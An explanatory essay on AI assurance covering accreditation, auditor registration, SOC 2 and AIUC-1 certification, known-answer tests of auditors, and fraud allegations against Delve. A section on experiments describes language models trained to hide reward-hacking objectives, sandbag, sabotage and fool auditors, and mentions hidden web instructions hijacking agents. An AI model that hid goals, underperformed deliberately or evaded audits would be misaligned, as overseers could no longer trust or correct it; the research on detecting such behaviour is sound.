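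The accreditor's assessors see only a few of the certifier's audits. They check whether the auditors do their job properly, but they don't test the client's AI. The certifier also pays the accreditor, which creates a weaker form of the conflict of interest in the previous link. UKAS is Britain's only national accreditation body, so it is harder for a certifier to switch to a more lenient one, though it can seek accreditation abroad.

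Accreditors from other countries examine UKAS and ANAB under ISO/IEC 17011, normally at least once every four years. They check how each body chooses its assessors, reaches decisions and handles complaints. Accreditors that pass recognise one another's work, so a British bank can accept a certificate from a certifier accredited by ANAB. The reviewing accreditors are three steps removed from the loan scorer and have no reason to look at it.

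The chain does protect the bank against some problems, such as a certifier that sells certificates without visiting the client or approves a system it designed. A developer with a working management system may also notice faults sooner. But everyone in the chain could do their job properly without finding out whether the scorer treats men and women alike.

### Assessing a laboratory's own method in confidence

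Testing laboratories have a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which does cover whether a method gives correct results. A laboratory may use a method it invented and never published if it validates the method by producing evidence that the method is fit for its purpose. The accreditor's assessors, who include a specialist in that kind of test, read the procedure, watch the staff carry it out and check the evidence. They must keep what they learn confidential.

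Suppose a laboratory has a secret method for measuring lead in drinking water. It buys a reference sample with a known concentration of 10 micrograms per litre, measures it ten times and gets an average of 9.7. An accreditation assessor can see that the method reads about 3% low, and can require the laboratory to correct for this or include it in the margin of error. Customers learn that an expert has checked the method without learning how it works.

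Customers can also find out which tests the expert checked. The accreditor publishes a list of the tests the accreditation covers, with the laboratory's own methods listed by name or number. The laboratory's reports must identify the method it used, so a customer can check whether that method is on the list.

Of the existing safeguards, accreditation comes closest to solving the problem of a secret audit method, because someone competent and independent has read the procedure. An assessor who understood lending would have caught the auditor in the earlier example who sampled only full-time workers. Accreditation is less effective against deliberate fraud. In 2017 British police began investigating the manipulation of quality-control data at Randox Testing Services, a forensic laboratory with UKAS accreditation. The manipulation cast doubt on about 10,000 samples, many from drug-driving cases.

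AI tests are harder to validate because most of them have no reference sample. For example, no chatbot has a known rate of harmful answers to check a test against, since the rate depends on what people ask and what counts as harmful. Brown adds that AI outputs vary from run to run, and that the profession hasn't settled how many runs are enough. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), assurance claims are difficult to verify or compare without common benchmarks and metrics. Britain's National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to fill this gap.

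ISO/IEC 17025 allows other kinds of evidence when there is no reference value. A laboratory can change the conditions slightly to see whether the result holds, try a second method, or compare its results with those of other laboratories. These checks would expose an erratic AI test but are less likely to expose one that is consistently wrong, because laboratories that all use the same poor dataset can agree on a wrong answer.

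The problem is much smaller for narrow tests. To validate the loan-scoring test, an assessor would check that the software changes the applicant's sex and nothing else, that the sample represents the people who apply, and that repeating the test gives the same result. The assessor could also plant a bias of known size in a copy of the scorer and see whether the auditor measures it correctly. An accreditor could examine this test with existing techniques, but would have little basis for assessing an auditor that wanted accreditation to judge whether AI systems are "safe".

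### Whether to register auditors or accredit firms

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government chose to start by registering individual auditors because it thought the market was too young for certifying their processes or accrediting their firms.

Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, is slow and expensive. The roadmap compares it with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost deters many firms. AI auditors combine processes differently for each client. The government worried that a certificate would suggest agreement on best practice where there is none, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improved.

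It objected to accrediting assurance firms because their services differ so much that common requirements would be hard to write, and because few technical standards exist to accredit them against. It thought professional registration was more feasible because there was already demand for it, including from BCS, the British professional body for computing. It proposed starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature, though it judged that an official regulator for the profession might be premature.

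Most of the 15 people Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but they couldn't agree on who should run it, and many proposed their own organisation. Several organisations, including BABL AI, already train and certify AI auditors. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. If experienced auditors don't bother to get a certificate, having one could mark the holder as a beginner. Certificates can also go out of date quickly, because assessing the newest models takes different skills from assessing older ones. The sample is small, and several interviewees sell or run such schemes, but they identified real weaknesses in the route the government chose.

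There is a good case for accrediting firms now, at least for some tests. Private companies are already setting up their own schemes, and if governments wait for the market to mature, the sellers may have written the rules by then. Groves and colleagues warn of this risk and report broad agreement that governments or national accreditation bodies should support certification in some form. UKAS already has the staff and legal standing. It could begin with a few well-defined tests and add others as standards appear.

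One fear is that accreditation would entrench weak methods. Several interviewees cited the impact ratio in New York's Local Law 144 as a warning, and one pointed out that it measures bias without considering whether the tool is accurate. A firm accredited to calculate that ratio would have little reason to develop a better measure. Laboratory accreditation partly addresses this problem with a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits without seeking approval each time.

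The cost of accreditation might also shut out small firms, though the accreditor could reduce this risk by charging according to a firm's size and the number of tests it offers. A small firm that could afford accreditation would gain more from it than a famous one, because buyers have less other information about the small firm.

Brown takes a third position, that the profession already has most of the rules it needs. Accountants have long used an international standard called ISAE 3000 for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. It covers independence, evidence and how to report a conclusion. The accountancy body ICAEW agrees in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the standard can apply to AI, but says it is open to debate whether the standard is sufficient.

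The European Union has tried this approach on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the biggest online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because few agreed criteria existed and each firm had to write its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, lobbied for rules based on ISAE 3000, which makes Brown's admission that the technical part went badly more credible.

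ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance, and the bank should check which one it has. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the developer's claim is correct. Under limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether it noticed anything to suggest that the claim is wrong.

The European experience supports the government's view that the standards are immature. But registering individuals does little for a buyer when the firm keeps its method secret. A registered auditor may be skilled and honest and still use an untested procedure that nobody outside the firm has read. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 for a few narrow tests would help that buyer more, and Britain could introduce it alongside registration.

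### What became of the UK consortium

The roadmap promised a consortium to build the new profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported the consortium's launch in June 2026, nine months later. BCS leads it with support from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published *Going pro?* with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

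In its first year, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a way to register people who follow it, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from clients. BCS says a professional register is a likely way for auditors to show that they follow the code.

Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026. According to techUK, the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the information list in September, with DSIT's support. The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund appears to be delayed. The roadmap scheduled the first round of applications for spring 2026, but techUK's programme for a meeting on 28 September still listed the fund as about to open.

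British buyers therefore don't yet have an official register of auditors to check. Once one exists, it will be of little use unless someone can remove auditors from it. Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme will need a way to punish malpractice, and two of their interviewees suggested that regulators do this. A voluntary code doesn't give anyone the power to punish an auditor who never signed it.

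### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026, while Britain was still designing its scheme, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) began selling one that combines a SOC 2 examination with an AIUC-1 certificate. They say it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

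A SOC 2 examination always covers a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is much stronger evidence. The criteria are public, and the AICPA will take comments on a proposed update until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

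AIUC-1 covers risks peculiar to AI agents that SOC 2 does not, such as hidden instructions in a web page that make an agent misuse its access. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit. AIUC-1's quarterly tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to auditors and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. These tests are the certification's main advantage over the ISO/IEC 42001 chain, because testers try to make the AI misbehave.

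The table shows who does each job under the three schemes.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with a consortium of outside contributors |
| Approves the auditors | National bodies such as UKAS | US state licensing boards; other accountants review firms' work | AIUC |
| Chooses the auditor | The client | The client | The client |
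| Examines records and controls | The certifier | The accountant | An approved firm, such as Schellman or BSI |
| Must test how the AI behaves | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |
| Issues the result | The certifier | The accountant | AIUC |

AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Its founders argue that this keeps it honest, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. Zeltser compares the arrangement with that of the credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

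The founders' argument works only if AIUC would expect to lose more in claims on a faulty agent than it earns from the vendor. As an invented example, suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 a year from a vendor in fees and premiums, and the vendor's agent has a fault with a 4% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount of the policy. If the policy covers $1 million, the expected claims are $40,000 a year, so AIUC still makes money by passing the agent. If it covers $5 million, they are $200,000 a year, and AIUC does better to refuse. The argument fails if the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, and weakens if another insurer carries the risk. A buyer should therefore ask how large the policy is and who would pay the claims.

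AIUC also helps clients prepare. According to Schellman, the process usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's own team looking for gaps in the client's policies, safeguards and testing, then helping the client address them. This probably makes the agents safer. But AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor to enforce a ban on consulting like the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

AIUC publishes its requirements and has a good reason to hide its scenarios, since developers could train on them. For a buyer, the important gaps are in what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. KPMG, the first of the four largest accounting firms to get a certificate, got it for one agent, which interviews its staff to record their expertise. CFO Dive quotes a KPMG executive as saying the certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does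 not provide immunity from risks.

Zeltser recommends that buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask to see the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should ask what AIUC tested for the controls on safety and societal effects, since a vendor can satisfy some of those controls with documents alone. A vendor can meet all of these requests without revealing any test scenarios.

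### Four questions about accreditation

The same firm can hold accreditations that mean very different things. ANAB, an independent national body, has accredited Schellman to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman was also the first firm to get approval to audit against AIUC-1 from AIUC, the company that sells the AIUC-1 certificate. Zeltser calls that approval accreditation too. Sensiba also holds an ANAB accreditation, and describes its accreditation from AIUC as "provisional".

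Other credentials are weaker evidence that a firm can audit AI. An assurance firm's own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that it manages its AI in an orderly way, but has no bearing on whether it can audit anyone else's. A firm with UKAS accreditation to certify information security has not shown UKAS that it can test an AI system that scores loan applications. If a firm's employees hold AI training certificates, it has trained staff, but those certificates do not accredit the firm.

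Such claims can be convincing because the public tends to assume that somebody has checked. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they go on sale. A buyer can expose most empty claims with four questions. The table gives invented answers from the firm that audited the loan scorer.

| Question | Empty answer | Answer the bank can check |
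|---|---|---|
| Who accredited you? | "A leading international body" | UKAS, with an accreditation number that the bank can look up in UKAS's own directory |
| For which activity? | "AI assurance" | Testing credit-scoring software for differences between men and women |
| Under which standard? | "ISO standards" | ISO/IEC 17025, with the firm's in-house method on the published list of tests |
| Until when? | "We've been accredited since 2024" | In force on 3 March, when the firm ran the test, and due for reassessment next year |

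The bank should look up the answers itself, because a firm can keep an accreditor's logo on its website after its accreditation has been suspended. The bank should also compare the answers with the work it is relying on. If the firm is accredited only to certify management systems, the bank should treat the firm's bias test as unaccredited work, even if the accreditor is well respected.

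## Testing the auditor on cases with known answers

Accreditation depends on a specialist reading the auditor's procedure, but someone who can't arrange that can still judge the auditor by its results. In a known-answer test, the auditor examines a system without being told its known faults, and the tester checks the auditor's report against them. The auditor can keep its method secret because the tester needs only the report.

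### Four tests that leave the method secret

The bank can test the firm that audited the loan scorer by planting a fault with the developer's help. The developer makes a copy of the scorer that takes three points off the score of every woman who works part-time, and sends it to the firm as if it were an ordinary product. The criteria allow a difference of one point, so the firm should fail it. If the firm passes it, it may have sampled too few part-time workers or may not have run the test. The bank can't tell which, but either is a good reason to doubt the firm's other passes.

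The developer can also submit the same system twice, several months apart and under different names. If the verdicts differ, at least one of them is wrong. Matching verdicts are only weak evidence that the firm's method works, because a firm that approves 90% of systems at random would give the same verdict twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Repeat submissions are especially useful when the firm uses AI to do the auditing. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI code checker 110 faulty programs. It flagged 10.7% of them on average in a single reading and 30.0% at least once over eight readings, so whether it caught a fault depended partly on luck. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor brings out of a model can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

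A third option is to send the system to a second firm. If the two firms disagree, the bank knows it has something to investigate. But they may agree because they share a blind spot, particularly if both use AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, built on seven families of models, whose nine votes were worth only about two independent ones.

Finally, the bank can pay for a back-check like those in Gujarat. An independent expert rescores 50 of the auditor's 500 applications and compares the results. This exposes invented figures and careless work, but the expert should write new software, because the auditor's may contain mistakes that don't show in the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that such hidden details can produce an audit's conclusion by themselves. They applied a six-point check to their own audit of five safety tests on two models,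 and none of their results qualified as confirmed.

Of the four tests, only planting faults can show what share of faults the auditor finds. The other three show whether the auditor agrees with itself or with someone else, and answers that agree can both be wrong.

### What a pass is worth

The false pass rate is the share of faulty systems that an auditor approves. For example, if 200 of 1,000 loan scorers are faulty and the auditor passes 95% of the 800 sound ones, it passes 760 sound scorers. If its false pass rate is 30%, it also passes 60 faulty ones. The bank is considering one of the 820 scorers that passed, so the chance that it is faulty is 60/820, or about 7%.

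If the false pass rate is 90%, the auditor passes 180 faulty systems, and the chance that a passed system is faulty rises to 180/940, or 19%. The chance was 20% before the audit, so a pass from this auditor is almost no evidence that a system is sound.

In general, let *b* be the share of systems that are faulty, *f* the false pass rate and *s* the share of sound systems that pass. The chance that a passed system is faulty is

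*bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

The formula also shows why a firm's track record can mislead. If only 2% of systems are faulty, even the auditor with the 90% false pass rate can truthfully say that 98% of the systems it approved were sound, mostly because developers built so few faulty ones.

A low false pass rate isn't enough, because an auditor who fails every system never passes a faulty one. The table compares four invented auditors who each examine the same 1,000 systems.

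| Auditor | Faulty systems passed, of 200 | Sound systems passed, of 800 | Chance that a passed system is faulty | Chance that a failed system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 760 | 7% | 22% |
| Lenient | 180 | 760 | 19% | 67% |
| Too strict | 60 | 400 | 13% | 74% |
| Fails 70% of systems at random | 60 | 240 | 20% | 80% |

The careful, strict and random auditors all catch 70% of the faults. A test that used only faulty systems would rate them equally, although the random one provides no information. The tester therefore has to include sound systems and count how many the auditor fails. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report their detection and false alarm rates together or not at all.

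One of Dong's experiments shows how misleading a detection rate can be without the false alarm rate. An AI checker flagged 87.7% of faulty scientific programs, but it also flagged 68.7% of correct ones. If 20% of programs were faulty, a flagged program would have a 24% chance of being faulty, hardly more than the 20% chance before the check. Some of the checker's objections were that one step of a program didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong described the task as that single step, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, but the detection rate also fell, to 72.8%.

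### How many cases the test needs

An auditor that finds 20 of 20 planted faults may still miss some faults later. If its true detection rate were 86%, it would have about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰), so at the usual 95% confidence level, the result shows that its rate is at least 86%. If it finds 14 of 20, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

These ranges affect how much a pass tells the bank. If 20% of systems are faulty and 95% of sound ones pass, the chance that a passed system is faulty is below 4% after the perfect score. After 14 of 20, it could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. A rival that found 17 of 20 would have a range of about 62% to 97% for its detection rate. That overlaps so much with the first firm's range that the bank couldn't be confident the rival was better.

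The same uncertainty applies to false alarms. An auditor who passes all 20 sound systems in a test might still fail up to 14% of sound systems in the long run.

If an audit costs £100,000, testing an auditor on 20 faulty and 20 sound systems would cost £4 million. Planting all 20 faults in one system would be much cheaper, but the results would be less reliable, because an auditor who finds one fault will look harder for the next, and one who skips a step may miss ten faults at once. Few buyers could afford the full test alone, so they would have to share the cost.

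### How laboratories do it

Testing laboratories already share such tests through proficiency testing, in which one organisation sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their answers. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to take part in proficiency tests or similar comparisons where suitable ones exist.

The organisations that run the tests have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17043, and the current version is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023). It covers their impartiality, confidentiality and the statistical design of the test. It also covers how they establish the right answer, make sure every participant gets an equivalent item, and evaluate the results.

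For a test of lead in drinking water, the provider prepares a large batch with 10 micrograms per litre, checks that the bottles match and sends one to each laboratory. It then converts each result into a z-score, which is the difference from the right answer divided by a standard deviation chosen for the test. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the laboratory with the secret method, which reported 9.7, scores (9.7 − 10) / 0.5 = −0.6. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction requires action. A laboratory that reported 11.8 would score 3.6 and have to find out why.

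Some of this would be easier with AI. Every copy of a piece of software is identical, so the provider wouldn't have to worry about bottles that differ or samples that spoil. ISO/IEC also define "laboratory" broadly for this purpose, to include every kind of body that tests, inspects or certifies. An accreditor could have a contractor build five faulty and five sound loan-scoring systems a year and send them to every firm that audits such systems. After four years, each firm would have a score on 20 faulty systems and 20 sound ones.

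By then, the firm might have changed its method. Dong added one sentence to an AI checker's instructions, telling it to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover. The number of faulty programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The checker may also have raised more false alarms, though the sample was too small to be sure. A firm that keeps its method secret could make a change like this without any client noticing, so each score should be labeled with the version of the method it applies to.

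### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

Forensic laboratories have long used proficiency tests, and courts hear about the results. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines tests in which specialists decide whether two bullets came from the same gun. Error rates on the tests sold by a major provider, Collaborative Testing Services, are usually 1% or less. But the tests are fairly easy for a competent examiner, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. A provider of tests for AI auditors would face the same pressure if the auditors were its customers.

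In 2023 the same company issued a much harder test. Each examiner compared four bullets with one from a known gun, and none of the four matched. One came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners correctly ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches. A committee of the examiners' professional association confirmed that the mistakes were genuine. Some examiners had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results.

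Nearly half of the answers on those three bullets were "inconclusive", so the error rate depends heavily on whether those answers are counted. False matches made up 19% of all answers (161 of 840), but 37% (161 of 433) when the inconclusive ones are left out. AI auditors can also say that they lack the evidence to reach a conclusion, and an auditor who said so about every hard case would look excellent if the tester ignored those cases. Scurich and Albright want every answer to count under scoring rules that the tester states and justifies.

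Laboratories may also work harder when they know they are being tested. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, some laboratories measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure a customer's sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments for the test. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that examiners recognise test samples because their packaging and paperwork differ from those of ordinary cases.

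The remedy is a blind test, in which examiners don't know the case is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this in six departments, including toxicology and fingerprints. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the centre studied how real evidence arrives in each department, then made test cases that look the same and added them to the normal workflow. Its examiners still take the annual open tests that accreditation requires.

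An AI assurance firm could agree to something similar by accepting in its contracts that one or two clients each year might be testers. Posing as a client would be fairly easy in a remote audit, since the tester would need only a working system and plausible documents. If the firm visits offices and interviews staff, the tester would need a real developer's help.

### Experiments on auditors of AI models

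Since 2025, researchers have run known-answer tests on people and software that look for hidden behaviour in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developer didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. That was encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar teams that would succeed runs from 19% to 99%.

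People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its internal workings. It found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same model to develop it. To find behaviours planted in other models, a second agent held many conversations with each one. It found 7 of 10, but a person had to read through the suspicious conversations.

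*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

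The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. But allowing ten guesses made the test easier, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured false accusations. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three sound ones, some with odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours investigating them and classified only one correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three sound ones. It named the sandbagging model it had missed as the only one that should be released. With up to 80 more hours and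 permission to train the models further, it got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

Auditors have also done well in such a test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two they had not trained to do so. An experienced auditor used a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, and finding three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

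The automated part of that audit, working alone, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when averaging the scores and summarising about 2,100 conversations. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A buyer could ask any firm that uses such tools whether a person reads the worst individual results or only the summary.

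The table compares the results. In Dong's test, an AI had made the faults while writing the programs, and hidden tests had revealed which programs were faulty. In the other tests, researchers planted the faults.

| Test | Auditor | Faults found | Sound systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat access | 35.5% of attempts | The test had no sound systems |
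| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with its best tool | 58.0% of attempts | The test had no sound systems |
| Taylor and colleagues | People who could not train the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same people, allowed to train them | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Dong | AI code checker, eight readings | 30.0% of 110 | 16.0% of 150 |

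These rows can't be used to rank the auditors, because the tasks differed so much in difficulty, but they do show that an auditor's performance on one kind of fault doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. Even within Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the groups had the same planted behaviours and differed only in training method.

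More access didn't reliably help either. Tools that let the agent inspect a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that only sent the model text. On the hardest models, the agent scored lower with 9 of 12 tools than with none. It sometimes ignored useful evidence and sometimes followed a false lead from the tool. Deep access may still be necessary for some audits, but a firm that advertises it should be able to show what that access helps it find.

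### How far assessors disagree

If known-answer tests are too expensive, the bank can at least check whether different assessors reach the same conclusion. The best evidence comes from ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Investors use these ratings much as the bank would use an audit, and each rating agency has its own method.

MIT Sloan reported that the ratings from five prominent agencies had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Squaring that gives 0.37, so one agency's ratings account for about 37% of the variation in another's. An investor who switched agencies could therefore see a company's rating fall from good to mediocre.

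*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) divides the disagreement into three sources. Differences in which matters the agencies considered (scope) accounted for 38%, and differences in how much each matter counted towards the total (weight) accounted for 6%. The remaining 56% came from agencies measuring the same matter differently (measurement).

Two audits of the loan scorer could differ in the same ways. One firm might examine age as well as sex, which is a difference of scope. Both might examine sex, but one could report the average change in score and the other the largest, which is a difference of measurement. Published criteria can settle the scope and the weights, but they may leave much of the measurement to the unpublished procedure. If audits resembled ESG ratings, measurement would be the largest source of disagreement, and publishing the criteria alone would not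 remove it. A narrow requirement such as the one-point limit should produce less disagreement than a vague one such as good labour practices.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on specific issues. An auditor who already thinks well of a developer may similarly give it the benefit of the doubt in each unclear case.

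Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG ratings still contain useful information despite their disagreement, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. Known-answer tests avoid these problems, since each firm can keep its own method and try to improve its score.

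None of the studies described here sent one AI system to several commercial assurance firms and compared their verdicts. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write that most approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are usable or effective. They tried their own framework on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The framework identified problems in these systems, but this can't show what share it missed.

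A group of banks could start by paying two firms to audit the same loan scorer against the same criteria. If one firm passes it and the other fails it, the banks can ask both for the loan applications they based their verdicts on and run those through the scorer themselves.

### What a good score can't show

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one particular behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Planted faults can also be harder to find, as when Taylor and colleagues trained their models specifically to fool auditors, which few developers would do. A tester can make the test more realistic by including faults from past incidents, such as those in a hiring tool that an employer had to withdraw, along with invented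 ones.

The tester can also be wrong about the answers. Dong looked at 57 faulty programs whose faults several AI checkers had all missed. For 44 of them, two AI raters agreed that the written specification didn't settle what the program should have done, so it would be unfair to blame the checkers for missing them. In other experiments, some apparent false alarms were real defects in material that Dong had believed to be clean. Before the test, someone other than the tester should confirm that each planted fault breaks the published criteria and that the sound systems meet them.

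A single score can hide a complete failure on one type of fault. Dong also tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match the files they came from. It caught all 49 reports with mismatched numbers, but none of the 25 in which somebody had used the same false number everywhere. A firm with an overall detection rate of 66% might therefore catch every fault of one type and none of another, so the buyer should ask for results by type of fault.

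Old test systems also become less useful as firms learn the answers, just as test items do when developers train on them. The provider has to keep making new systems, which adds to the cost.

Rare and severe faults are the hardest to cover with these tests. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of one kind of fault, a firm would have to find 299 out of 299 planted examples. At £100,000 per audit, that would cost nearly £30 million, not counting audits of sound systems. For the worst failures of advanced AI models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon despite its safeguards, there may not be 299 realistic examples to plant. A high score on ordinary faults is weak evidence of how well the firm would catch these failures, so someone with the necessary clearance would still have to examine the method itself.

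## Recognising an audit that was not done

Known-answer tests are expensive, and they measure how well an auditor does the work. An auditor can also skip the work and sign the report anyway. A secret method makes this easier to hide, but such a report often has odd features that a relying party can notice without knowing the method. The most detailed example is a set of allegations about the company Delve, still unproven in May 2026.

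### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and for certification against ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023. According to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, the company was soon worth $300 million and won a place at Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor. Delve promised compliance in days instead of months, and its customers included AI companies such as Lovable.

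In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. Some of them compared notes, and in March 2026 one published the results under a pseudonym. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and sending customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received.

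The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a stock sentence about scanning devices and found it in 493. Later accounts often described these as 493 nearly identical reports, but the search shows only that they share that sentence. The spreadsheet also included test entries with names such as "sdf" and several drafts for one company, so the 494 files don't represent 494 customers.

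Shared test results are more serious than shared sentences in the description of a company's security, since many companies buy the same cloud services and describe them in the same way. The drafts included 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 gave the same test results, and all stated that the auditor could not test four of the controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, each report stated that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor could not check whether the company deleted departing customers' data.

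It is very unlikely that all 259 companies kept every customer for three months. If each had a 99% chance of doing so, which is generous, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be less than one in 500,000. According to the result for cybersecurity insurance, the auditor could not test the control because there had been no security incidents. That reason doesn't fit the control, because an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

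The drafts also had blanks for the customer's signature, company description and network diagram. DeepDelver found some drafts in which the auditor's opinion, tests and results had been written before the customer filled in those blanks.

All of this concerns drafts, and an auditor could replace every result before signing. DeepDelver says the final reports were the same as the drafts apart from the digital signature, and shows this for two companies. It says the same of every other company in the spreadsheet but doesn't show the comparisons. The central question is therefore whether the auditors did their own tests between draft and signature, and only their working papers could settle it.

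### Delve's reply and what others have established

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company fakes reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the templates come from the auditors. It adds that reports overlap because customers adopt the same controls, and that the ready-made board minutes were only starting points for customers to edit.

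The reply explains why the lists of controls matched, and perhaps the test steps too, but not why the results matched. Delve says customers received a draft report before the auditors tested anything, which is consistent with the order of events DeepDelver described. Delve does not say why those drafts contained results.

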